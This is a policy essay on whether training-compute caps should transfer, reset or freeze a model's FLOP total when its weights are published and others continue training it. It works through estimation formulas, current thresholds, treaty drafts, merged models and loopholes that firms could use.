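# Whether releasing model weights freezes, transfers or resets a model's compute ledger

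## Training compute, caps, and what publishing weights changes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. The European Union and some US states use it to identify models that need oversight. Some proposals would also cap it, making it unlawful to train a model with more than a set number of operations. Such a cap is easy to state for a firm that trains a model from scratch and keeps it. It gets harder when the firm publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then download them and continue training. The rule has to settle whether the operations used before publication count against the next trainer's cap (transfer), no longer count (reset), or remain recorded as a fixed total alongside a new, smaller limit on further training (freeze).

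### Weights, operations and the stages of training

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is mostly a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. To answer a prompt, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, by multiplying and adding. Training sets the weights' values. The computer runs the model on a piece of data, measures the error in the output, works out how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this process an enormous number of times, each time with another piece of data.

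In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then refines the model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers combine these methods freely. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) explains that the Chinese firm DeepSeek finished its 2026 flagship by training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning, and merging their skills into a single model. All these methods change the same weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can use any of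 them.

The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. The law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a single A100 would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Developers get there in months by running thousands of chips at once.

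### Why regulators count operations

Regulators turned to compute because it helps predict a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions on text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as the number of operations spent on pre-training rises, a relationship described by the scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks, though less evenly, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it misbehaves. Compute also has practical advantages over any direct measure of danger. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm it afterwards without revealing trade secrets. Heim and Koessler still call it an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it as a first filter and base the choice of safeguards on tests of what the model can do.

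Training compute has become a weaker proxy for capability since they wrote. One estimate cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* is that better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the compute budget would. Post-training also matters far more than it did. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss after pre-training but scored 127 and 149 on a composite index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored only 137 on the same index, although its loss was clearly lower than o3's, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on the labs' figures. A 2025 article by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, and Google DeepMind's policy writers describes a starker case. DeepSeek's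 R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition through reinforcement learning that used about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute.

A compute ledger is the running total of training compute that a rule attributes to a model or a developer. It can combine one firm's pre-training and another firm's reinforcement learning into a single FLOP count, but a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add a good deal more capability than a FLOP of pre-training, so the total may be a poor guide to capability.

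There is also some dispute about what belongs in the total. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. A recital of the EU's AI Act instead includes all compute meant to enhance the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The 1% figure is now dated. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training, a form of post-training that relies on reinforcement learning, was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. A cap that covers published models needs the wider definition anyway, since much of what people do to downloaded models is post-training.

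### From parameters and tokens to a number

Few developers report FLOP directly. Outsiders usually estimate the pre-training total from two other figures:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the steps described above. Running the model forward over one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working back through the layers to find each weight's share of the error costs about twice as much, so four more.

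Many recent models need an adjustment, because they use a design called mixture of experts: the model has many blocks of weights and sends each token through only a few of them. N is then the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. So

6 × (49×10^9) × (33×10^12) ≈ 9.7×10^24 FLOP.

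Using all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would give about 3.2×10^26 FLOP, more than thirty times too much. The estimate also leaves out post-training, including those specialists. Another 3×10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the pre-training figure, would take the model past 10^25. If a regulator set a cap at that number, whether the model exceeds it could depend on whether post-training counts.

Training compute is easier to estimate for models with published weights, since anyone who downloads the file can count the parameters. For closed models whose developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to track a trend over ten years but of little help in telling whether a model used 9×10^24 FLOP or twice that.

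### How large the runs are

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, and compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and often far less. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes post-training. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, thought the strongest Claude models had probably used more than 10^26. But Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has said that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, 机器之心 reported.

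Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further, are mostly smaller. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters (Kimi Team, 2025, *Kimi K2*), which comes to about 3×10^24 FLOP by the formula. Its successor, Kimi K3, was the largest open-weight release as of mid-2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active (*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, 2026). K3 would have needed about 9.7×10^24 FLOP with K2's token count and about 2.1×10^25 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. These are scenarios, since they borrow other models' token counts, but they put K3 at around 10^25 FLOP, some 25 to 50 times below Grok 4.

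### Caps and trigger thresholds

Current laws set trigger thresholds for training compute rather than caps, which nobody may exceed. A developer may cross a trigger threshold and continue training as long as it meets the duties attached. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the system secure. California and New York attach duties at 10^26 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required reporting at the same level until President Trump revoked it.

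A counting rule can burden a company more under a cap than under a trigger threshold. Suppose a rule counts all the compute that went into a downloaded model against the small company that downloaded it. The company may have to file documents and run tests under a trigger threshold, while under a cap it may have to stop, or may never have been allowed to start. An argument that works for one therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to the other.

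No global cap on training compute is in force, and limits on frontier training are still only proposals or voluntary steps by companies. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and that each lab hold at each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures but objected to basing a limit on loss, because loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. He also warned that labs held to a limit on pre-training would have a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning. Similarly, if a compute cap covered only pre-training, developers could shift their compute to whatever it left out, and further training of a published model would be an obvious choice.

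### What changes when the weights are public

Moonshot AI posted the full weights of Kimi K3 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on July 27, 2026, under a licence that lets anyone download, modify, fine-tune and run the model on their own machines, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. If the company deleted the page, copies already downloaded would still work, and it could not recall them. By contrast, a developer that sells access over the internet keeps the weights on its own servers and can withdraw the service.

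Publishing a model's weights also lets others train it. OpenAI and Google offer open-weight families too, but keep their most capable systems closed, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The firm that trains and releases a model is the publisher, and the released model is a base model. Anyone who trains it further, by whatever method, is a continuer, and that training is a continuation. A lineage is a model together with all the models whose weights it was built from.

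Developers can use a published model without continuing its training. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, a coding start-up, used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2, and that another American company, Thinking Machines, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model. Training on data from Kimi does not by itself put Kimi's weights into the new model, so the Thinking Machines model would not belong to Kimi's lineage. A lineage therefore misses some of the ways one model can benefit from the compute used to train another.

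After release, the publisher also loses track of further training. While a model stays in-house, one organisation does the training and can keep one set of records. Once the weights are public, anyone can rent chips anywhere and continue training for as long as their money lasts, with no technical need to tell the publisher. The weights are a list of values and do not include a count of the operations that produced them.

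### Three firms and one cap

Suppose the cap on training compute is 10^25 FLOP. Firm A trains a model from scratch with just under that amount and publishes the weights. Firm B downloads A's model, trains it further and publishes the result, and firm C does the same with B's.

| Firm | What it does | FLOP it spends | FLOP embodied in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | trains from scratch, publishes | 9×10^24 | 9×10^24 |
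| B | continues A's model, publishes | 6×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 |
| C | continues B's model | 6×10^24 | 2.1×10^25 |

No firm has used as much compute as the cap allows, but training the final model took more than twice that amount in total. The figure for A is plausible because it is slightly below the pre-training estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The three rules determine B's remaining compute differently. Under transfer, B's count starts at A's total, 9×10^24 FLOP. Its headroom, the compute it can still use before reaching the cap, is then 10^24, a sixth of the planned amount. Under reset, B starts at zero and has the full 10^25. Under a freeze, the regulator closes A's total at release and holds B to an allowance, a smaller limit that covers only the continuation. The allowance may be a fixed number of FLOP or a share of the base model's total.

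A cap must also specify whether it applies to a single training run, the total for a lineage, or all the training one developer does. This choice partly determines whether releasing weights resets or transfers the ledger. A per-run cap with no further rules acts as a reset because B's run is a new run, while a per-lineage cap transfers the earlier compute by design. In the example, the cap is breached only if compute is counted by lineage.

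If the cap exists to stop anyone from having a model above a certain capability, the relevant figure seems to be 2.1×10^25 FLOP, at least to the extent that FLOP track capability. If it exists to limit what any single organisation can build with its own chips, the relevant figures are 9×10^24, 6×10^24 and 6×10^24. What should B's and C's ledgers show on the day each downloads the weights?

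## The case for passing the full total to whoever continues training

Under transfer, firm B's ledger opens with A's total, and B can add only 10^24 FLOP before it reaches the cap of 10^25. If B uses all of that and publishes the result, C's ledger opens at 10^25 and C may not train the model any further. A could also add only 10^24 FLOP if it kept training the model itself, so publishing the weights does not change the count.

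### Same training, same weights

Large training runs often stop and restart. The developer periodically saves the weights in a file called a checkpoint and, after a fault, resumes from the latest one. Nobody would treat the restart as a new model with an empty ledger. Supporters of transfer see no difference when developer A releases its weights and developer B continues the training. If B uses the data and settings that A would have used, B ends up with roughly the model A would have made. The match isn't perfect, because publishers usually leave out the optimiser state, a set of running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, but B can rebuild those with a little extra training.

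A model that one firm trains with 1.5×10^25 FLOP can be as capable, and as dangerous if misused, as one that two firms train in turn with the same total. If the cap exists to keep models below some level of capability, it makes little sense to ban the first and allow the second.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe a developer that owns a model just below a regulatory threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would cross the threshold and bring legal duties. The developer could instead fine-tune the old model on general-purpose data, using less compute than the threshold but enough to cross it when added to the original training compute. If the law ignores the sum, the developer gets a comparable model without the duties. The example concerns thresholds that trigger duties, but it applies equally to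 a cap, and to cases where one firm trains the original model and another fine-tunes it. Pistillo and Villalobos want the law to treat models with the same capabilities equally, whatever technique produced them, although they would count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original compute.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help regulators, describes a similar case in which a customer trains one model in stages, moving between providers or accounts so that no stage reaches a reporting threshold. A regulator who found this would add the stages together. A public download can lead to the same final model without the firms planning it. Under transfer, the regulator doesn't have to find out whether A and B had an agreement, because the total is the same either way.

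The weaker step in the argument is the assumption that equal compute means equal capability. A FLOP of reinforcement learning may add more than a FLOP of pre-training, so two models with the same total can differ a good deal. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a base model that took 9×10^24 FLOP eighteen months ago is about as good as one that takes 2.3×10^24 today, but transfer still counts the full 9×10^24 against whoever continues training it. A defender can reply that any cap in FLOP has this fault, since it also counts every operation by a developer who trains inefficiently from scratch. That seems right, but it means the case for transfer depends on how well a FLOP cap works.

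### Counting the whole causal history

The most thorough version of the idea is a short set of draft rules posted in 2023 on a forum for AI safety researchers. The rules set two thresholds for training runs. Past the lower one, the Frontier threshold, government or international inspectors must monitor the run live and may pause it if the model looks too dangerous for the precautions in place. Past the upper one, the Horizon threshold, the run is forbidden unless a supermajority of an expert board accepts the developer's safety case and the representatives of all the international parties agree.

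Both thresholds apply to the size of a run's compute graph, which includes every computation that causally contributed to the run, back to before September 2021. The count covers the base model, if the run is fine-tuning, and any model that may have written some of the training data. It is recursive, so if another model wrote part of the base model's data, that model's training counts too, and so on.

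In the example, B's run would start with A's 9×10^24 FLOP plus the training compute of every model that supplied A with data. The argument from weights doesn't justify including those data suppliers. The causal count would add all of Kimi's training to the Thinking Machines model, which is outside Kimi's lineage, because Kimi K2.5 generated some of its data. The case for including it is that the teacher's compute shaped the new model even without passing on its weights, and that a rule covering only weights would push developers towards distillation, which copies a model's behaviour through its outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos report distilled models that match ordinary ones with 60% less compute.

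Taken literally, the rule would catch nearly everyone. Web text collected today contains the output of many chatbots, and developers often can't tell which ones. If one of them was Grok 4, trained with about 5×10^26 FLOP, a single page of its output would bring a small new model's total to about fifty times a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

The proposal addresses this with a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which a developer can skip the accounting. Everything that goes into the run must be either random numbers or data that provably existed before September 2021, joined in random order. A model that starts from random weights and trains on an old snapshot of the web meets the test. Such a snapshot contains little text from capable models, because September 2021 was more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The random order presumably stops a developer from using a modern model to put the material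 in a helpful sequence. But the wording still seems to let a developer use a modern model to choose which old documents go in, and that choice can be very valuable.

A continuation of recently published weights cannot qualify for the safe harbour, because those weights are neither random nor old. A continuation of GPT-2, which OpenAI finished publishing in 2019, could qualify. The safe harbour is less useful now than it was in 2023, because a developer who relies on it today has to leave out five years of text and code. Most commercial models would therefore need the full accounting.

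The count also uses "standard FLOP", which adjust for numerical precision. Chips multiply numbers faster when they are stored in fewer bits. A multiplication of 8-bit numbers counts as 1.0, one of 16-bit numbers as 1.2 and one in a common 4-bit format as 0.7, though the proposal leaves these figures open to negotiation. If A trained in 8 bits and B uses 16, B's headroom of 10^24 standard FLOP allows only about 8.3×10^23 actual multiplications.

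### Wording in other cap proposals

Anthony Aguirre (2025) sets out a similar count in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI. He wants governments to block the development of superintelligence, partly through a hard limit on "the total compute going into any AI model output", which he proposes in the chapter *How to not build AGI*. The limit would start at 10^27 FLOP. The countries or states that host AI systems would impose it and could adjust it later.

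The essay's *Appendixes* define what goes into that total. Aguirre starts from the set of computations whose results, if changed, could change the model's output. When it is unclear whether a computation belongs to the set, the accountant includes it. For a fine-tuned model, the total is the base model's training compute plus the fine-tuning and any computation used to prepare its data. For a distilled model, the total includes the larger teacher's training compute. The definition therefore transfers compute to a new model from its teacher as well as from its base model.

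Aguirre's stopping rule ends the recursion where a human has made a significant change to the input, rather than at a fixed date. A journalist who rewrites a chatbot's draft would presumably end the recursion, while a program that strips out the draft's formatting would not. The rule doesn't define "significant" any further, so a developer could argue that light human editing of a synthetic dataset removes the teacher model's compute from the count. The rule also leaves out failed training runs that people discarded on their own judgement. Runs that an automated system tried and rejected would by implication count, which matters more now that AI agents do a growing share of research.

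Even 10^27 FLOP doesn't go far once teachers count. Two of Grok 4's size would use all of it.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier treaty draft, gives less guidance on this point. It would have countries ban the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, a limit based on "the compute required to develop artificial intelligence systems", but it has no clause on base models or fine-tuning. Because the ban applies to systems and covers people who only hold or run one, the natural reading counts all the compute that went into the system. But once A's weights are free to download, B could argue that developing its own system "required" only the continuation.

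Miotti's ban on possession would put everyone with a copy of DeepSeek-V3 in breach, whether or not they trained it further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a later draft, puts the training of this open-weight model at 3×10^24 FLOP, which is above Miotti's limit. Miotti also expects the limit to fall as algorithms improve, and each cut could make more previously lawful downloads unlawful. A cap that covers only training would avoid this, although a developer continuing to train a model could still suddenly lose its remaining compute allowance when the limit fell.

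Other drafts handle further training separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four set compute limits. The 2025 agreement limits total training to 10^24 FLOP and post-training to 10^23. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and others, sets a cap of 10^27 but requires a licence for modifications that raise a model's capability, whatever their FLOP. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) does the opposite of transfer by leaving pre-existing open resources out of a developer's total, though it counts teacher models used for distillation.

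### Headroom belongs to the branch

With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a base model released at 90% of the cap leaves everyone who continues training it the same 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly a year's work for a hundred Nvidia A100 chips at their rated speed. Chips reach perhaps 20% to 60% of their rated speed during training, so finishing in a year would take a few hundred.

Each continuer has this headroom separately. If a hundred firms download A's model and each uses 10^24 FLOP to train it further, they use 10^26 in total, ten times the cap, and none of them breaks the rule. One firm could do the same by training a hundred variants. Transfer limits the compute used to train any one model, but not the total used by one company or worldwide.

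The headroom also depends on which version is continued. Suppose B spends 6×10^23 FLOP and publishes its result with a total of 9.6×10^24. Anyone who continues from B's version has 4×10^23 left, while anyone who continues from A's original still has 10^24. Someone who has used up the headroom on one branch can start another from an earlier version, but they lose what they gained on the first.

The publisher therefore decides how much compute everyone after it can add. If the base model has used a share f of the cap, whoever continues training can add at most (1 − f)/f of the base model's compute. At 90% of the cap, that is about 11%. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about a fifth of its base model's compute, and adding that much is possible only if the base model has used 83% of the cap or less. A publisher that wants others to build on its work could stop training earlier, or release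 an intermediate checkpoint alongside the finished model. A publisher that doesn't want others to use its own model to compete with it could release the model at exactly 10^25.

### Merged models and shared ancestors

Developers can combine two models with the same architecture by averaging their weights. Suppose B adds 6×10^23 FLOP to A's model, a firm D separately adds 5×10^23 to it, and someone merges the two results. The merged model's total depends on how the regulator counts the compute used to train A's model, which both versions share.

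| Method | Calculation | Total, FLOP | Against a cap of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add both parents' totals | 9.6×10^24 + 9.5×10^24 | 1.91×10^25 | nearly twice the cap |
| Count A's training once, add both continuations | 9×10^24 + 6×10^23 + 5×10^23 | 1.01×10^25 | just over |
| Take the larger parent | 9.6×10^24 | 9.6×10^24 | under |

The first method counts A's training twice, although it happened once. The error grows with each merge. If developers merge siblings for three generations, the method counts A's training eight times and gives a total of more than 7×10^25 FLOP for a model whose training used little more than 9×10^24. Aguirre's definition avoids this because he counts a set of computations, which includes each computation only once. A model's total is then the sum of c(r), the compute used by run r, over every distinct training run in its ancestry.

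Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, reach the same answer for merged models. They would count a shared base once and add the compute unique to each branch. They are less consistent about separately trained models that a developer joins into one mixture-of-experts model. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would sum to 10^26, but they suggest counting only the largest, 10^25, because combining models tends to pool existing abilities and adds few new ones. They admit that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, and in that case they would add the totals.

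Counting each run once requires better records than a single number on a model's download page, because a person who merges two models has to know which runs the models share. Under the second method in the table, B and D can both obey the cap, and a third person can then break it by merging them on an ordinary computer. The merge takes so little compute that nobody monitoring chips would notice. The larger-parent method avoids that result but leaves out some real training. Since merging adds less capability than the summed compute suggests, I expect a regulator would choose the larger-parent method for convenience.

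### When the base model's total is unknown

A practical objection is that B may not know how much compute A used, because only the publisher knows how many tokens the model was trained on. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the lower of the two estimates for Kimi K3 leaves 3×10^23 FLOP for whoever continues training it, while the higher one puts the model at twice the cap.

Estimates improve if the publisher cooperates. Erben and colleagues propose that developers calculate the total twice, once from the model's parameters and tokens and once from the number of chips, their speed, their running time and their utilisation. Across 23 models, the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would then take the geometric mean, which is within about 20% of either estimate. They are right that this is accurate enough for legal thresholds, which are a factor of ten apart, but it isn't accurate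 enough near a cap. If A's true total is 9×10^24 and the estimate is 18% too high, A's total is recorded as 1.06×10^25, which leaves B no room under the cap.

An official figure would help more than a better formula. The publisher would declare a total at release, the regulator would check it, and everyone who continued training the model would use it, even if it was slightly wrong. Aguirre proposes something close to this, with good-faith estimates at first and cryptographic proof of the total later. If a publisher declared nothing, the regulator could assume the highest plausible figure. Few firms would then want to build on that model, so the publisher would have a reason to declare the total. This works only if developers disclose which base model they used, and finding those who don't is a separate technical problem.

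### Small users and blocked adaptation

Many people fine-tune published models, and few have the means to do anything a cap should cover. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. It seems absurd for a hospital that adapts a model to its own records to inherit the compute total of a company with tens of thousands of chips.

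Under a cap, though, the inherited total matters to the hospital only if the base model is so close to the cap that the hospital's own training would push the total over it. Preference optimisation, a common post-training step that teaches a model to favour better answers, took about 5×10^20 FLOP for Tülu 3 405B, an open model built on Llama 3.1 405B, by Erben and colleagues' estimate. The 10^24 FLOP left between A's model and the cap would cover that two thousand times.

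Ignoring additions below a minimum size would remove that case. Erben and colleagues already suggest that developers need not track in detail operations that together take less than 20% of the total. Their suggestion is about reporting, and a cap would need a stricter version. If each continuer could ignore its own 20%, four in a row would double the total (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07). So the limit has to apply to the sum of everything added since the base model. Even then, it raises the real cap by a fifth, and the rule starts to look like a freeze with a small allowance.

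A fixed minimum lets uncounted compute build up more slowly. The 2025 agreement starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, which takes 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a week and which hobbyists wouldn't reach by accident. If a regulator ignored continuations below that size, it would take a thousand of them in sequence to add 10^25 FLOP.

Some useful work is larger than that, such as teaching a model a language it handles badly or training it to refuse dangerous requests. One option is to exempt training that makes models safer, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends leaving out work done only to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety techniques are often hard to separate from those that add capability. Their caution looks wise for published models, because the regulator would have to judge why strangers were training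 them. A formal exception like the one at the Horizon threshold would be safer, but it would require the consent of every treaty party, which no hospital is going to seek.

The last reply is that, under transfer, a firm that finds 10^24 FLOP too little can still train its own model from scratch with the full 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million in 2024, so 10^25 would cost about $10 million and A's remaining headroom about $1 million. Training a new model up to the cap is therefore possible for a firm with $10 million but not for one with $2 million. The smaller firm also couldn't spend more than about $1 million on training A's model further.

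## The case for starting the count again from zero

Under reset, firm B downloads A's model and starts with an empty ledger. B may use the full 10^25 FLOP to train it further, ten times what transfer would leave, and never needs to find out how much compute A used. The firm with $2 million could spend all of it on training A's model further.

The fullest defence of this position is in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier. They propose accounting rules for laws that attach duties to a model's training cost or compute. Their first principle is that a developer counts everything its project spends, but their second excludes the compute behind open resources that already existed, such as a model that anyone can download for free. They didn't write the principles for a particular law and take no position on the thresholds, so applying the second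 principle to a cap goes beyond what they designed it for.

Proponents give two reasons for starting the count again from zero. The first is that records of where open resources came from are unreliable, so a count that depended on them would be unreliable too. The second concerns risk and would hold even if the records were perfect.

### The capability floor

Once A publishes its model, anyone can have a model that good by downloading it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier call this a "zero-effort capability floor".

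Suppose a criminal wants a model that can find flaws in hospital software. He can download A's model whether or not a regulator lets B train it further, so stopping B takes nothing away from him. B's training matters only if B's model is better at the job than A's and he can get hold of it. The risk that B adds is the difference between the two models:

added risk = risk from B's model − risk from A's model

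A's 9×10^24 FLOP went into both the model A released and B's modified version, so that figure is a poor guide to how much the two differ. B's own compute is a better one. If B uses 10^21 FLOP to improve the model's Welsh, B's ledger shows about 9×10^24 FLOP under the transfer rule, or 90% of the cap, for a model hardly more dangerous than the one A released. Under the reset rule, it shows 10^21 FLOP.

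People who debate open weights call this added risk the marginal risk. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, that a model adds very little risk if it only matches what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. They use the idea to help a developer decide whether to release a model, while Casper, Bailey and Schreier use it to decide what a developer should count. In both cases it matters that nobody can recall published weights, so the capabilities already available to people can increase but not decrease.

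The term "zero-effort" fits downloading a model better than using one. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of compute and expertise, which puts them mainly within reach of well-resourced groups. The floor is therefore lower for a criminal with a laptop than for a company with a data centre. A continuer can raise the criminal's floor with little compute, because a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves. That work would hardly show in B's ledger under any of the three rules.

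### Who else has used the argument

Casper, Bailey and Schreier agree with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of major AI companies, that developers may use some practical approximations when they count compute. But the Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute doesn't mention open resources. Its closest recommendation is that a developer that combines several separately trained models and trains the result further should treat this as one model, "with all the resulting computation". The brief also recommends leaving out discarded branches of a project, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. By that test, A's training belongs in B's total because B's model contains A's weights, so the brief supports transfer if it supports either rule.

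The US government came closer to the floor argument in a January 2025 export rule, which required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even above 10^26, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Restricting a model's export achieves little if foreigners can download a better one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary of the rule, noted that the exemption would cover more powerful closed models as developers published stronger open-weight ones. The government later rescinded the rule.

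This version of the argument was more consistent than the accounting principle. A firm that trains its own model from scratch with 9×10^24 FLOP and only matches A's model adds no more to what the public can do than someone who downloads A's model and leaves it unchanged. Under the accounting principle, the firm counts all 9×10^24 FLOP and the downloader counts nothing. The US exemption treated the two alike because it compared models by their power, regardless of how developers had built them. It wasn't a full reset, because it set a separate limit on further training of open models.

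China's draft export controls of October 2026 would also exclude technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

### Publishing a model to clear one's own ledger

If open resources are exempt, a developer could train a model up to the limit, publish it, then download it and continue training with an empty ledger. Casper, Bailey and Schreier include two safeguards against this. A regulator may still count resources that the same developer released within about six months before the new project began. "Developer" also covers legal entities in a formal partnership, so a company can't avoid the first safeguard by handing the work to a partner.

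| Who continues A's model | When | Can the regulator count A's 9×10^24 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| A itself | two months after release | yes |
| A's formal partner | two months after release | yes |
| A itself | seven months after release | no |
| B, after an informal understanding with A | the next day | no |
| B, a stranger to A | the next day | no |

If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, A's 9×10^24 FLOP will be equivalent to only about 5.2×10^24 after the seven-month wait. That is still half a cap's worth of training that no longer counts. A can also use the wait to train a second model from scratch. It can then publish that model too and alternate between the two, always continuing the one it released more than six months ago.

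The definition of a developer depends on paperwork. Firm A could publish its weights along with its data, its training code and a blog post about what it would have done next. Firm B, which shares a large investor with A, could then carry out those plans without either firm signing anything. Competition authorities face the same difficulty with firms that match each other's prices without agreeing to.

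Two firms can also take turns. Firm A publishes a model's weights, firm B trains them further and publishes the result, and A then continues training B's version. The safeguard covers resources that A released, but B released this version, even though it still contains A's earlier training. A could avoid the count immediately, unless the regulator traced B's version back to A's original release. In that case, A would only have to wait until that release was more than six months old.

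Both safeguards deliberately leave out a stranger who continues the model, because the principle is meant to protect that person. This trade-off seems reasonable under a trigger threshold, since a firm that waits seven months to escape some reporting and testing probably loses more than it gains, and few would bother. Under a cap, waiting may be the only lawful way to get a larger model, which would make it far more worthwhile.

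The principle also has an exception for base models already past a threshold. The exception would matter little under a cap, because a base model could lawfully exceed the cap only if its developer trained it before the cap took effect.

### How large the final model can get

Call the cap K, and suppose n firms train a model in turn, starting with the publisher. Each starts from the previous firm's published weights and spends no more than K. The final model can embody up to

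K + K + ... + K = n × K

and every firm has obeyed the rule. In the example with A, B and C, the limit is 3×10^25 FLOP. Ten firms could reach 10^26, where duties begin in California and New York, and fifty could match Grok 4's 5×10^26. At roughly $10 million for each 10^25 FLOP, no firm in a chain of fifty would need more than $10 million. Under transfer, the limit is K however many firms take part.

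But the chain is slow because each firm has to wait for the one before it. With about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a firm could perform 10^25 FLOP in a month. Fifty such firms would need a little over four years, even if each began the day the previous one published. If each link took six months, they would need 25 years. An uncapped developer whose compute grew fivefold a year, as frontier compute has since 2020, would get from K to 50K in under two and a half years.

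Old compute also loses value while the chain grows. Suppose each link takes nine months, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months. When B finishes, A's K is worth half as much as B's, so B's model is about as good as one trained from scratch with 1.5K using the latest methods. C's is equivalent to 1.75K. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never passes 2, so no model in the chain is ever equivalent to more than a single run of 2K using the latest methods. If each link takes t months instead, the limit is K / (1 − 2^(−t/9)), or about 4.8K for three-month links and 13.5K for one-month links.

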